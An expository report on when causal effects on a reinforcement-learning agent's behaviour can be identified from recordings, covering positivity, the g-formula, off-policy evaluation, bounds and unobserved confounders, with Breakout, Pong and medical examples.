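# Identifying Causal Effects on an Agent's Behaviour When Interventions May Set Any Concept

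## The question and the concepts it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward for the results. The environment may be a video game, a warehouse or a simulated robot. The trained agent is often a large neural network, and it is hard to tell from its weights why it acts as it does. Researchers who want an explanation therefore tend to ask what the agent would have done if some feature of its situation had been different. Causal inference, the field that studies such causal questions, includes theory on when data can answer them and when no amount of data can. One difficulty in applying this theory to agents is that many of the situations researchers want to ask about never occur while the agent acts.

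In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Suppose we want to know whether an agent moves its paddle left because the ball is to the left. We can answer this from the code of StayAlive, a scripted player in Tosch's (2020) *System Design for Digital Experimentation and Explanation Generation*. It moves left when the ball's horizontal position is less than the paddle's, right when it is greater, and otherwise does nothing. Recordings alone may not give us the answer, because good play consists largely of keeping the paddle under the ball, so the two positions are correlated in the recordings of any agent that plays well. In Tosch's setup the ball starts in one of four configurations, and a program that replayed a memorised sequence of moves for each, ignoring the ball after the opening frame, could leave the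 same recordings as StayAlive. To tell the two programs apart, someone has to move the ball somewhere it would not have gone in normal play.

Agents that learned to play by themselves can mislead in the same way. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation above 99% between the opponent's and the ball's positions, so an agent can play well by lining up with the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Maps of the screen regions that mattered to the agents' decisions looked reassuring because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to the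 level of random play. That drop alone does not show that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, because they had also never trained on a screen with a paddle missing. For one group of agents, however, the researchers had extracted the policy as a readable decision tree, and the tree did compare the heights of the two paddles.

### Decision processes and policies

The standard description of such a game is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) defines an MDP by four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R. The agent begins in one of the permitted start states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and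 action. In Breakout, the state must include the ball's velocity as well as the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks, because a still picture does not show which way the ball is travelling. The actions are left, right and nothing, the game's code determines T, and the reward is the points scored.

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may be random, in which case π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. StayAlive is a policy that fits on three lines. A trained network is also a policy, but nobody can read its rule directly.

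### Structural causal models and interventions

Transition probabilities alone are ambiguous because they may describe what an onlooker would see after an action or what would happen if somebody forced that action. These can differ, and a structural causal model distinguishes the two. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which such a model has variables inside the system, background variables from outside it, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one equation for each inside variable that determines its value from some of the other variables.

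Their example of an MDP in this form is a shop. At the start of a day the stock is full (S = 1) or empty (S = 0), the manager restocks (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and the day ends with a profit (Y = 1) or without one (Y = 0). Two of the equations are

X ← S ⊕ U₁

Y ← S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The background variable U₁ stands for operating errors and equals 1 with probability 0.9; U₃ stands for price fluctuations and equals 1 with probability 0.1. A third equation carries the stock over to the next day. The numbers are artificial, but they make the contrast easy to see.

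An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, describe this as cutting a variable off from its causes. They note that visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, so the probability of illness given a visit is high. But making someone visit the doctor does not make them ill, so the probability of illness given do(visit) equals the ordinary probability of illness.

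When the stock is empty and the manager chooses not to restock, the shop makes a profit on 10% of days. If the owner forbids restocking when the stock is empty, the shop makes a profit on 82% of empty-stock days. The percentages differ because U₁ enters the equations for both restocking (X) and profit (Y). When S = 0 and the manager chooses X = 0, U₁ must be 0, so the profit equation reduces to Y = U₃, which is 1 with probability 0.1. When the owner imposes X = 0, the choice carries no information about U₁. Profit is then U₁ ⊕ U₃, and the probability that exactly one of them equals 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

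Researchers rarely know the equations. More often they have a causal diagram, which contains much less information because it shows only which variables may enter which equation. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic with two treatments where changing one sign in the recovery equation reverses which treatment is better but leaves the diagram unchanged.

An agent playing a game can be described in the same format. The policy is the equation for the action, with the current state as input, and the transition function is the equation for the next state. In software, the random seeds serve as the background variables, and once Tosch fixes them, the policy and the environment both become deterministic functions.

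In reinforcement learning, interventions usually set the agent's action. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own play can learn the effects of its actions directly from its experience, because it has access to the causes of its own choices and so no hidden factor can affect both action and reward. That argument does not cover the Breakout question, which is about the position of the ball, because the agent does not choose that position. The do() notation still applies. In Schulte and Poupart's example from hockey or soccer, one can define the effect of injuring a player or moving the player away from the goal just as one can define the effect of taking a shot. This report calls features of the environment that people can name, such as the ball's position or the number of enemies, concepts.

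### When an effect is identifiable

A causal effect is identifiable when the distribution of the available data, together with the stated causal assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) defines this formally for the class of models that the researcher's assumptions allow. An effect g is identifiable if any two models P₁ and P₂ in the class that imply the same distribution of observable data also satisfy g(P₁) = g(P₂). The usual effects are not identifiable if the class includes every conceivable model, and each assumption that a researcher is willing to defend makes the class smaller. More data brings a researcher closer to the true distribution of the observations, but it cannot determine the effect if two models in the class share that distribution and give different values for it. Even when an effect is identifiable,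 an estimate from a finite sample may be poor.

The definition also gives a way to prove that an effect is not identifiable. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) explains that it is enough to construct two models that have the same diagram and observational distribution but differ under the intervention.

For example, suppose that in a simplified version of Pong, the ball is high or low with equal probability, the opponent's paddle matches its height exactly, and the agent's paddle is in the middle. One possible agent moves towards the height of the ball, and another moves towards the height of the opponent's paddle.

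| Situation | Agent that reads the ball | Agent that reads the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: ball and opponent both high | up | up |
| Observed: ball and opponent both low | down | down |
| do(ball = low) | down | down |
| do(opponent = low) | up in half of cases | always down |
| do(ball = low, opponent = high) | down | up |

The two agents behave identically in every situation the recordings contain, so a researcher choosing between these two models cannot work out the effect of the opponent's position from recordings, however long they are. The effect of the ball's position, by contrast, is the same in both models, because an opponent that copies the ball will follow it wherever the experimenter puts it. Identifiability therefore depends on both the question and the data, and the same recordings may be enough to answer one question but not another. The example also shows that the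 original wording is ambiguous, since both agents move "because of where the ball is", one directly and the other by way of the opponent. To find out which object's position the policy uses, the experimenter has to separate the ball from the opponent, which never happens in the recordings.

In the real game the opponent lags slightly behind the ball, so their positions differ in a few frames and the case is less absolute. The general condition is positivity, which requires that whatever occurs under the intervention also has non-zero probability in the data. Theorists often assume it from the start. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026), for example, takes every observed distribution to be strictly positive. This is a strong assumption for recordings of a competent agent.

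Schulte and Poupart prove a lemma that gives an example of a sufficient assumption. If the record includes all the direct causes of the manipulated variable, then, conditional on those causes, the probability of an outcome given an observed value equals its probability when do() sets the variable to that value. In Breakout, the direct causes of the ball's position are the previous state and action, which a simulator can log in full. The lemma is then useful for exactly those combinations of past and present that appear in the log.

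### Effects on actions and effects on outcomes

Explaining an agent's behaviour is different from explaining its performance, and a concept can matter to one but not the other. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At a junction, the sign points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is exactly as long. The sign therefore influences which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The same researchers had already argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that dividing the credit for an agent's decisions among the features it observes does not show how much each feature contributes to its performance.

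The difference is easy to write down. Let s be a state and s′ the same state with one concept changed, for instance with the ball moved to the left. The effect on the probability that the agent's next action is a is

π(a | s′) − π(a | s)

Only the policy appears in this expression. The effect on later reward is

v(s′) − v(s)

where v(s) is the total reward to be expected, usually with later rewards discounted, when the agent follows π from s onwards. To compute v one needs the policy and the transition function together, applied over and over until the game ends.

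An intervention's effect on StayAlive's next action can differ greatly from its effect on later events. Moving the ball from the right of the paddle to the left reverses the agent's next action but normally does not affect whether the agent hits the ball, because the paddle has time to get there. Tosch reasons that to make StayAlive miss, an experimenter would have to put the ball both far to one side and low on the screen. How far and how low depends on the speeds of the ball and the paddle, which are facts about the game. Removing a brick cannot change StayAlive's next action, because its rule does not use bricks, but it may change the score and the path of the ball, and through that path the agent's later actions.

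An experimenter who can run the policy on a state they have constructed can measure an intervention's effect on the next action without continuing the game. To measure effects on outcomes, they must also be able to continue the game from the altered state.

### Which states an agent can meet

The limits of recordings depend on why a state is missing from them. Witty and colleagues divide the states of an MDP into three sets, using a small positive threshold α. On-policy states are those that the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy from a permitted start. A state is reachable if some policy leads to it from a permitted start with probability greater than α, and off-policy states are reachable states that are not on-policy. The remaining states are unreachable.

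Their illustration is a GridWorld, a board of square cells with a fixed start cell and a goal cell that gives a reward of +1. At every step the agent moves one column to the right and chooses only whether to stay in the same row, go up a row or go down a row. After k steps it is k columns from the start and at most k rows above or below its starting row, so it cannot reach the upper left and lower left corners of the board. It also cannot reach the region directly behind a wall, because it can never turn back after passing the wall.

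The cells on the path that the trained agent actually takes are on-policy. Cells that it could have entered by choosing differently are off-policy, and a researcher can collect data on them by having somebody else play or by making the agent take a few random steps. Neither method works for the upper left corner, which is unreachable only because of the rules of movement and the permitted start. Witty and colleagues point out that an agent placed there could still travel right and reach the goal. The corner would become reachable if the designer moved the start cell there.

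Whether a state counts as off-policy or unreachable depends on the threshold α. For example, an agent might go up a row only once in a hundred steps. It can enter the cell three columns along and three rows up only by going up three consecutive times, which it does with probability one in a million. If α is larger than that, the cell counts as off-policy, even though the agent will occasionally visit it. The choice of α matters more in a large game, because a complete description of the screen is so specific that even an ordinary state may have a very low probability. Witty and colleagues do not fix a value for α, and a claim that a state is off-policy or unreachable is incomplete without one.

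Some inputs that an agent could receive fall outside the partition. Witty and colleagues include in S only states for which the transition function is defined, so the rules of the game determine which states exist, including the unreachable ones. An agent that plays from images can take in far more images than the game has states, and nearly all of them are noise. S excludes random pixels because they correspond to no position of the ball or the paddle, so the rules do not determine what comes next. The network would still produce an action if given noise, so in that narrow sense an effect on its next action exists, but there is no effect on the outcome of the game because there is no game to continue.

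Concept space, a term Tosch takes from unpublished work by Kaleigh Clary, is the set of states that an experimenter can describe and set through concepts, whether or not any policy reaches them. It contains all the on-policy states, and it also contains unreachable states that an observer would still regard as meaningful positions in the game. Tosch conjectured that researchers can identify some causal effects only if they may intervene in this larger space. In the dissertation, Tosch leaves the proof to future work and notes that a complete one would have to argue that the interventions come from a distribution an agent could be expected to learn. It remains open whether the conjecture is true, under what assumptions about the simulator, and whether learnability is relevant to a claim about identification.

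## Why missing combinations of states leave an effect undetermined

Tosch's conjecture is of interest mainly because recording an agent, for however long, cannot answer every question about it. Part of an agent's skill is keeping some situations from arising, so recordings of a skilled agent often violate positivity and leave some questions unanswered.

### Positivity and the g-formula

The formal definition comes from work on medical treatment. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, consider a doctor who adjusts a patient's treatment over several visits. Under the observational regime, o, the doctor acts as usual and a statistician records what happens. Under an interventional regime, e, the doctor follows a rule that somebody else has laid down. Positivity holds if, for every event E that the recorded variables can describe,

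P(E; e) > 0 implies P(E; o) > 0

In mathematical terms, the distribution under e is then absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution under o. If all the variables are discrete, this holds exactly when every complete sequence of observations and treatments that can occur under the rule has some chance of appearing in the data. The data may also contain sequences that the rule would never produce.

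A formula for predicting the results of the rule shows why this matters. Take a rule with two actions. The doctor observes s₁, takes action a₁, observes s₂, takes action a₂, and the outcome is y. The probability of y under the rule is

P(y; e) = Σ P(s₁) · e(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · e(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) · P(y | s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂)

where the sum runs over all values of s₁, a₁, s₂ and a₂. This is the g-formula, which James Robins introduced in 1986. The factors written e come from the rule, so the researcher knows them, and the factors written P come from the recordings. Using recorded probabilities to predict another regime requires an assumption that Dawid and Didelez call simple stability: each observation arises from the history before it in the same way under both regimes. They stress that data from one regime can never establish this. Unrecorded variables that affect both the actions and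 the outcome can break it, but the examples below contain none, so that positivity is the only thing that goes wrong.

Suppose that a₁ never follows s₁ in the recordings. A conditional probability is a ratio, and here

P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) = P(s₁, a₁, s₂) / P(s₁, a₁) = 0/0

which is undefined. If the rule never takes a₁ after s₁ either, this does no harm, because e(a₁ | s₁) = 0 and the term vanishes whatever number one writes in the gap. If the rule does take a₁ after s₁, the sum gives positive weight to a number that the recordings do not supply.

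*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (Dawid and Constantinou, 2013) gives a small counterexample. A patient's first measurement, L₁, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The patient then receives a treatment (A = 1) or does not (A = 0), and the second measurement is L₂ = L₁ + A. The same equation holds under both regimes and there are no hidden variables, so simple stability is satisfied. But the strategy treats every patient, and the data contain no treated patients.

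To apply the g-formula, a statistician needs the expected value of L₂ for each combination of L₁ and A. A function that equals L₁ when A = 0 and equals 0 when A = 1 fits the untreated patients perfectly. It is a legitimate conditional expectation for the observational regime, because it is wrong only on events that have probability zero in that regime. For the strategy, however, it predicts an average L₂ of 0, when the true average is 1.5. The function L₁ + A also fits the untreated patients perfectly and gives the right answer, but the data give no reason to prefer it.

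Continuous variables raise a version of the same problem even when the data look plentiful. If doses vary continuously, the probability of observing any exact dose a₀ is zero, so an intervention that sets the dose to a₀ violates positivity. Dawid and Constantinou note that one can change the expected outcome at that single point to any value without contradicting the data. Assuming that the expected outcome varies continuously with the dose solves this problem. The assumption is unnecessary for the ball in an Atari game, which moves by whole pixels, but an experimenter who sets a simulated robot's joint to an exact angle needs it. The assumption is mild as long as the recordings contain angles on either side.

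Some authors require not only absolute continuity but also that every combination of values have positive probability or density. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) shows that this is stricter than necessary. In its example, the density is zero over a large region, but a standard rule for replacing an intervention with an observation still holds for almost all the values that occur. The stricter requirement is nonetheless common in the theory of which effects researchers can identify from a causal diagram. Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023), in *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, define identifiability using only models that give every combination of observed values a positive probability. They also recall that every conditional causal effect is identifiable if a researcher observes all the variables and knows their distribution.

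That last result settles the matter for games, where a simulator can log its entire state, only if the agent produces every combination of values. Even specialists can overlook this assumption. According to *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022), an earlier proof about which effects are not identifiable relied on a pair of models in which one observed variable equals zero with probability one. Such a pair proves nothing if the problem is defined only for positive probabilities. Kivva and colleagues supplied a new proof and found the same flaw in two other papers. A trained agent's data, however, could realistically include a feature that never changes.

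### Positivity for actions and positivity for concepts

Reinforcement learning already uses the g-formula, in what researchers call off-policy evaluation. The aim is to estimate how well one policy would perform from recordings of another, the behaviour policy. Bareinboim and colleagues show that the g-formula is equivalent to a weighting formula, in which the researcher multiplies each recorded reward by

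π(a | s) / P(a | history)

for every action in the sequence, where π is the policy under evaluation and P(a | history) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes the recorded action. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that π requires, the denominator is zero.

They illustrate this with a two-stage treatment problem in which the outcome is 0 or 1. Both formulas give an expected outcome of 0.6757 for the policy under evaluation, which matches the value they compute from the model's equations. Their table of probabilities also shows how much the result can depend on a small part of the data. The starting state is 1 in about half of all cases, and in those cases the behaviour policy takes the required first action just under 5% of the time. Each case where it does so gets a first-stage weight of about 21, and together these cases represent half the population. If the behaviour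 policy had never taken that action, half of the sum would be undefined. We could then conclude from the recordings only that the expected outcome lies between about 0.44, if every patient in the missing half has outcome 0, and 0.94, if every one has outcome 1.

Off-policy evaluation thus needs positivity of actions given the history. *Semiparametric theory and empirical processes in causal inference* (2015) explains that positivity "means treatment is not assigned deterministically". This is easy to arrange in a game, because the behaviour policy can occasionally take a random action. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) point out in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* that it may be unethical in medicine, because some patients would receive treatments that their doctors consider harmful.

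A question about a concept needs positivity of something else. If we ask how the ball's position affects the agent's next action, the ball's position takes the place of the treatment, and the rest of the state takes the place of the patient's history. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) gives the relevant result for three observed variables. The effect of X on Y, adjusting for Z, is

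P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

with the sum over z. Without any positivity constraint this effect is not identifiable. It becomes identifiable if P(x | z) > 0, that is, if every value of X can occur alongside every value of Z. When X is the ball's position and Z is everything else that the agent could react to, each ball position in the question must occur together with each arrangement of the paddle and the bricks.

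Random actions do not guarantee that the recordings include the combinations of states needed to determine an effect. In Breakout, a random action moves the paddle one step out of line, and a competent agent starts to correct the error at the next frame. The recordings will contain every action in many states but hardly any frames with the ball on one side of the screen and the paddle on the other. Better agents produce fewer such frames.

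Epidemiologists meet the same difficulty with chemical mixtures. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) analyses pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. In its data, five of the seven pesticide classes have pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88. The data may cover the range of each pesticide well and still contain few or no women with high exposure to one and low exposure to another. Hypothetically reducing one pesticide alone can then produce a mixture that no woman in the study experienced. The positions of the ball and paddle when a good player plays Breakout are likely to be an even more extreme case.

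Koo and colleagues also note that adjusting for more variables protects better against confounding but makes positivity harder to satisfy. If an agent may be reacting to ten other features of the screen, each present or absent, those features have 1,024 possible combinations, and the ball has to appear on both sides in every combination that matters to the question.

### The ball and the paddle

In a reduced version of Breakout, we can calculate exactly how much the recordings leave undetermined. The ball and the paddle are each on the left or the right of the screen, and the agent moves left or right at every frame. In the recordings, the ball and the paddle are always on the same side, which is the left in half of the frames and the right in the other half. One candidate policy for the agent moves to the side the ball is on, and another moves to the side the paddle is already on.

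| Ball | Paddle | Share of recorded frames | Policy that follows the ball | Policy that repeats the paddle's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 50% | left | left |
| right | right | 50% | right | right |
| right | left | none | right | left |
| left | right | none | left | right |

The researcher wants to know how much moving the ball from left to right raises the probability that the agent moves right. Changing the ball in a single frame leaves the paddle where it was, so the paddle keeps its recorded distribution, half left and half right. Write q for the probability that the agent moves right when the ball is on the right and the paddle on the left, and r for the probability that it moves right when the ball is on the left and the paddle on the right. The recordings show that the agent never moves right when both are on the left and always does when both are on the right. The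 adjustment formula then gives

effect = ½(q − 0) + ½(1 − r) = ½(1 + q − r)

The effect is 1 for the policy that follows the ball (q = 1, r = 0) and 0 for the policy that repeats the paddle's side (q = 0, r = 1), yet both policies generate exactly the same recordings. Since q and r can each take any value from 0 to 1, the effect can be anything in [0, 1]. The recordings still narrow the range, because before seeing them the researcher could have said only that the effect lies between −1 and 1.

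Now suppose that another player occasionally takes over, leaves the paddle on the wrong side and hands control back. Of 10,000 frames in which the original agent chooses the action, 200 (2%) have the ball and the paddle on different sides, 100 for each kind of mismatch. The original agent must be the one acting in these frames, because the other player's moves would be evidence about a different policy. The 200 frames are enough to identify the effect, because the researcher can now estimate both q and r.

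The estimate is noisier than one would expect from 10,000 frames. If the agent moves right in about half of the mismatched frames, q and r each have a standard error of 0.05, which gives the effect a standard error of about 0.035. If the same 10,000 frames were spread evenly over the four combinations, it would be about 0.007, a fifth as large. Even 0.035 is an underestimate, because it assumes the frames are independent, and 200 frames from a few stretches of play resemble one another. But if the agent's policy is deterministic and depends only on the two sides, one frame of each mismatch would be enough to determine the effect.

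The mismatched frames may also be unusual in other ways. For instance, a paddle is most likely to be on the wrong side when the ball is fast. If the agent also reacts to speed, the researcher has to include speed in Z, and then needs mismatched frames at low speeds too.

In Breakout, another player can supply the missing frames, so they are off-policy as Witty and colleagues define the term. In the simplified Pong of the previous section, no player can supply the missing frames, because a high ball never occurs with a low opponent under any policy. Even with recordings from beginners, experts and programs that press buttons at random, the effect of the opponent's height on the agent's next move, with the ball's height held at its recorded distribution, could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

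### Rare, uncovered and unreachable states

A version of this problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy only from a fixed set of recordings. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, describe an MDP with finitely many states in which the behaviour policy visits every state except s₁. The recordings contain no information about the reward at s₁, so the expected total reward of any policy that reaches s₁ with non-zero probability is not identifiable. The full value function of any policy, including the best one, is not identifiable either, because it includes a value for s₁.

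The uncertainty about a policy's expected reward depends on how often the policy enters s₁. If it enters s₁ in one game out of ten, and the total reward from s₁ onwards must lie between 0 and 1, not knowing that reward leaves a gap of 0.1 between the lowest and highest possible expected reward. A policy that never enters s₁ is unaffected. Offline learning can therefore often tolerate missing states. For example, one of the methods that Fu and colleagues propose requires the data to cover the states and actions of the best policy, but not every alternative.

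An explanation of the agent's behaviour cannot avoid s₁ if the question is about s₁ itself. The contrast with finding a good policy is clearest when s₁ is unreachable. The state then contributes nothing to any policy's expected reward, so someone who only wants a good policy can ignore it. But as long as the rules can process s₁, it is still meaningful to ask what the agent would do there and how the game would continue. Questions of this kind lead researchers to concept space.

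A combination of states can be missing from a sample because it is impossible or because, by chance, no one sampled had it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, demonstrate this with a sample in which all 15 people in one subgroup received a treatment. If the sample came from a population where people in this subgroup cannot go untreated, deterministic positivity is violated, and the effect is unidentifiable however large the sample. If they instead had a 1% chance of going untreated, and the sample happened to include no untreated people from the subgroup, only stochastic positivity fails. The effect is then identifiable in principle, but the researcher cannot estimate it from this sample without further assumptions. The counts are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs background knowledge to tell them apart.

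The gap in the second case is to be expected, although Zivich and colleagues describe the researcher as "unlucky". If each of 15 people has a 1% chance of going untreated, the probability that all 15 receive the treatment is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. The subgroup would need roughly 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one untreated person. Rare combinations in an agent's recordings behave in the same way, so a large file of frames can easily contain no example of something the agent occasionally does.

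Researchers have unusually good background knowledge about agents in games, because the rules are computer code. They can often work out whether a missing combination is rare for this agent, would occur only with a different player, or is excluded from every game by the rules. Longer recordings help with a rare combination, and recordings of other players help with one that this agent avoids, but neither helps if the rules exclude it. Combinations with very low probabilities are borderline, because the formal definition in *Positivity* treats a probability below some small ε as a violation. That ε has the same role as the threshold α that separates on-policy from off-policy states.

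### Changing the question, extrapolating and reporting bounds

Researchers who cannot obtain the missing data often change the quantity they estimate. They may restrict the population to cases with enough support, or replace the intervention with one that generates only well-supported values. Koo and colleagues note that the first practice is often called "moving the goalposts", and argue that anyone who does either has to ask whether the new quantity is still scientifically meaningful.

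These methods achieve very little in the ball-and-paddle example. Keeping only the paddle positions for which the ball appears on both sides leaves no frames. The effect of moving the ball and the paddle together is identified, but it is 1 both for the policy that follows the ball and for the policy that repeats the paddle's side, so it does not distinguish them. Another popular approach, the incremental intervention, multiplies the odds of each treatment by a constant instead of fixing the treatment. When the paddle is on the left, the odds of a ball on the right are zero, and multiplying them by any constant leaves them at zero. Zivich and colleagues note more generally that such alternatives are informative only if positivity holds for at least some values of the other variables.

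Real recordings usually contain more combinations of states. If the paddle lags a few pixels behind the ball, the data may be enough to estimate the effect of moving the ball two or three pixels with the paddle fixed. That estimate is reasonable as long as the researcher does not present it as the effect of moving the ball across the screen. This limit comes from a lack of data, and is separate from any view about which interventions researchers should consider.

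The second option is to keep the question and fill the gap with a statistical model. In the sample from *Positivity*, a logistic regression that assumes no interaction between the two background variables produces a treatment probability for the subgroup with no untreated members. Zivich and colleagues consider this suitable for stochastic violations, though it requires assuming that the form of the model is correct. More flexible methods also require assumptions. In their example, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives usable probabilities if each final branch must contain at least ten people, but with a minimum of five, its estimate for that subgroup can lead to division by zero.

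For the ball and the paddle, even a strong modelling assumption may not determine the effect. Suppose left is coded as 0 and right as 1, and the probability of moving right is β₀ + β₁B + β₂P, where B is the ball's side and P is the paddle's. The recordings imply that β₀ = 0 and β₁ + β₂ = 1, but they don't determine β₁ and β₂ separately. The policy that follows the ball has β₁ = 1, and the policy that repeats the paddle's side has β₁ = 0. Ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, would estimate β₁ at close to ½. That would be wrong for both policies, and more data would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

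Suppose the researcher then obtains one kind of mismatch, with the ball on the left and the paddle on the right, and sees the agent move right. The model now has a unique solution, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1, so the estimated effect of the ball is zero. This is correct if the agent copies the paddle's side. But an agent that moves right whenever either object is on the right would produce the same data, and for that agent q = r = 1, so the true effect is ½. The model excludes this agent because it assumes that the influences of the ball and the paddle add up, and the researcher can't test that assumption with the recorded frames.

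The third option is to report the range of answers consistent with the data. Khan and colleagues split the value of a policy into the contribution from cases where the behaviour policy sometimes takes the relevant action and the contribution from cases where it never does. They estimate the first part in the usual way. For the second, they begin by assuming that outcomes lie between known limits, which gives bounds of a type introduced by the economist Charles Manski. The interval [0, 1] for the ball-and-paddle effect and the range from 0.44 to 0.94 in the treatment example are both bounds of this type. They are valid if the assumed limits are correct, but such bounds are often wide.

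Khan and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming that the expected outcome is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between two cases. Suppose that the probability of moving right can change by at most 0.05 per pixel, and that the agent moves right half of the time at the edge of the recorded range. Six pixels beyond that edge, the probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A larger L gives wider bounds, so a researcher can try several values to see how large L can be before the conclusion no longer holds. Koo and colleagues apply the same principle to shifts in several exposures at once. In their simulations, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value at least as often as they should, while intervals from a standard method that assumed positivity missed it too often. The two methods also led to different substantive conclusions about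 whether one poorly supported shift in pesticide exposure affects the risk of hypertension.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about blood pressure but harder to defend for a game-playing agent's actions. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance measure, which is awkward for images because moving the ball across the whole screen changes only a few pixels. Many policies also have sharp thresholds. For example, StayAlive's probability of moving right jumps from 0 to 1 within a single pixel, so any L compatible with StayAlive must be at least 1 per pixel. With an L that large, the bounds for a ball position one pixel outside the recorded range are 0 and 1, the same as with no smoothness assumption.

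## What unobserved variables add to the problem

In the previous section's examples, the recordings contained every variable that mattered, but some combinations of values never occurred. A different problem arises when the recordings omit a variable that regularly takes all its values. Every combination of recorded values can then be common, which satisfies positivity, and the recordings can still leave an effect undetermined.

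An unrecorded variable does the most harm when it affects two things. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, define an unobserved confounder as a cause that a model leaves out and that affects more than one of the variables in it. In the shop example of Bareinboim and colleagues, operating errors were an unobserved confounder because they influenced both the manager's decision to restock and the day's profit. A hidden variable that affects only the agent's choice adds randomness to that choice but does not confound anything.

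A partially observable MDP (POMDP) divides the environment's state into a part that an observer receives and a latent part. Which variables are latent depends on who is observing. In an example that Schulte and Poupart discuss, a driver brakes on seeing the tail lights of the car in front, while a drone overhead films the positions of the cars but not their lights. The tail lights are latent only for someone who learns from the drone's footage, and for that person they confound the relationship between the driver's braking and the avoidance of accidents.

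### The injured player

Schulte and Poupart give an example from hockey or soccer. A player is healthy or injured and close to the goal or far from it, and the goalkeeper is healthy or injured. These three variables are independent, and each value has probability ½. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close. A shot scores if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is injured. Players know their own health, but a coach who works from match data sees only positions, shots and goals.

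Half of the shots in the coach's data score. Everyone who shot was healthy, so only the goalkeeper's health affected whether a shot scored. If the coach orders every close player to shoot, shooting no longer depends on health. Half of the shooters are now injured and cannot score, and the success rate falls to ½ × ½ = ¼.

The coach cannot discover this from the data. In a variant of the example, health still determines who shoots but has no influence on scoring. In both versions, players far from the goal never shoot, half of the close players do, and half of their shots score, so the match data would be identical.

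| Probability that a close player scores | Health affects scoring | Health does not affect scoring |
|---|---|---|
| After a shot in the match data | ½ | ½ |
| If the coach makes every close player shoot | ¼ | ½ |
| If the coach makes those who held back shoot | 0 | ½ |

The effect is therefore not identifiable. The mistake also affects longer calculations. If the policy is to shoot half the time when close, and a player who holds back keeps the ball half the time, the ordinary conditional probabilities give an expected ⅓ of a goal. The correct figure in the confounded model is ⅙.

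If the coach could record health, the adjustment would be

½ · P(score | healthy, close, shot) + ½ · P(score | injured, close, shot) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼

The zero in this sum comes from the model's scoring rule. A coach who did not know the rule could not estimate this value from the match data, because injured players never shoot, and could conclude only that the answer lies between ¼ and ¾. Recording health has removed the confounding but revealed a violation of positivity.

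We can separate the two problems by letting injured players who are close to the goal shoot one time in ten. Data that include health then give the right answer of ¼. In data without health, close players shoot 55% of the time, so neither shooting nor holding back is rare. But about 45% of their shots score, which is still the wrong prediction for what happens when everyone has to shoot.

### An agent's own experience and other agents' records

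A player who learned from their own shots would avoid the coach's mistake, because they would know whether they were injured when they took each one. This is called online learning. As described earlier, Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent in this setting can learn the effects of its actions from its own play. Given the inputs that drive the agent's actions, the ordinary probability of a reward after an action equals the probability under do(action). This remains true if the agent sometimes explores by choosing a random action, because the exploring policy uses the same observations.

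The argument requires that the policy that produced the data and the policy under study receive the same observations. This is guaranteed in online learning, when evaluating the policy that produced the data, and in environments that hide nothing. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned from the games of human masters. The data came from other players, but both players in Go see the whole board. Conditional and causal probabilities can differ only when the data come from a different policy, the learner cannot interact with the environment, and part of the state is latent.

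The agent's beliefs about what it cannot observe also cause its actions, so the conditioning set must include those beliefs and exclude anything the action causes.

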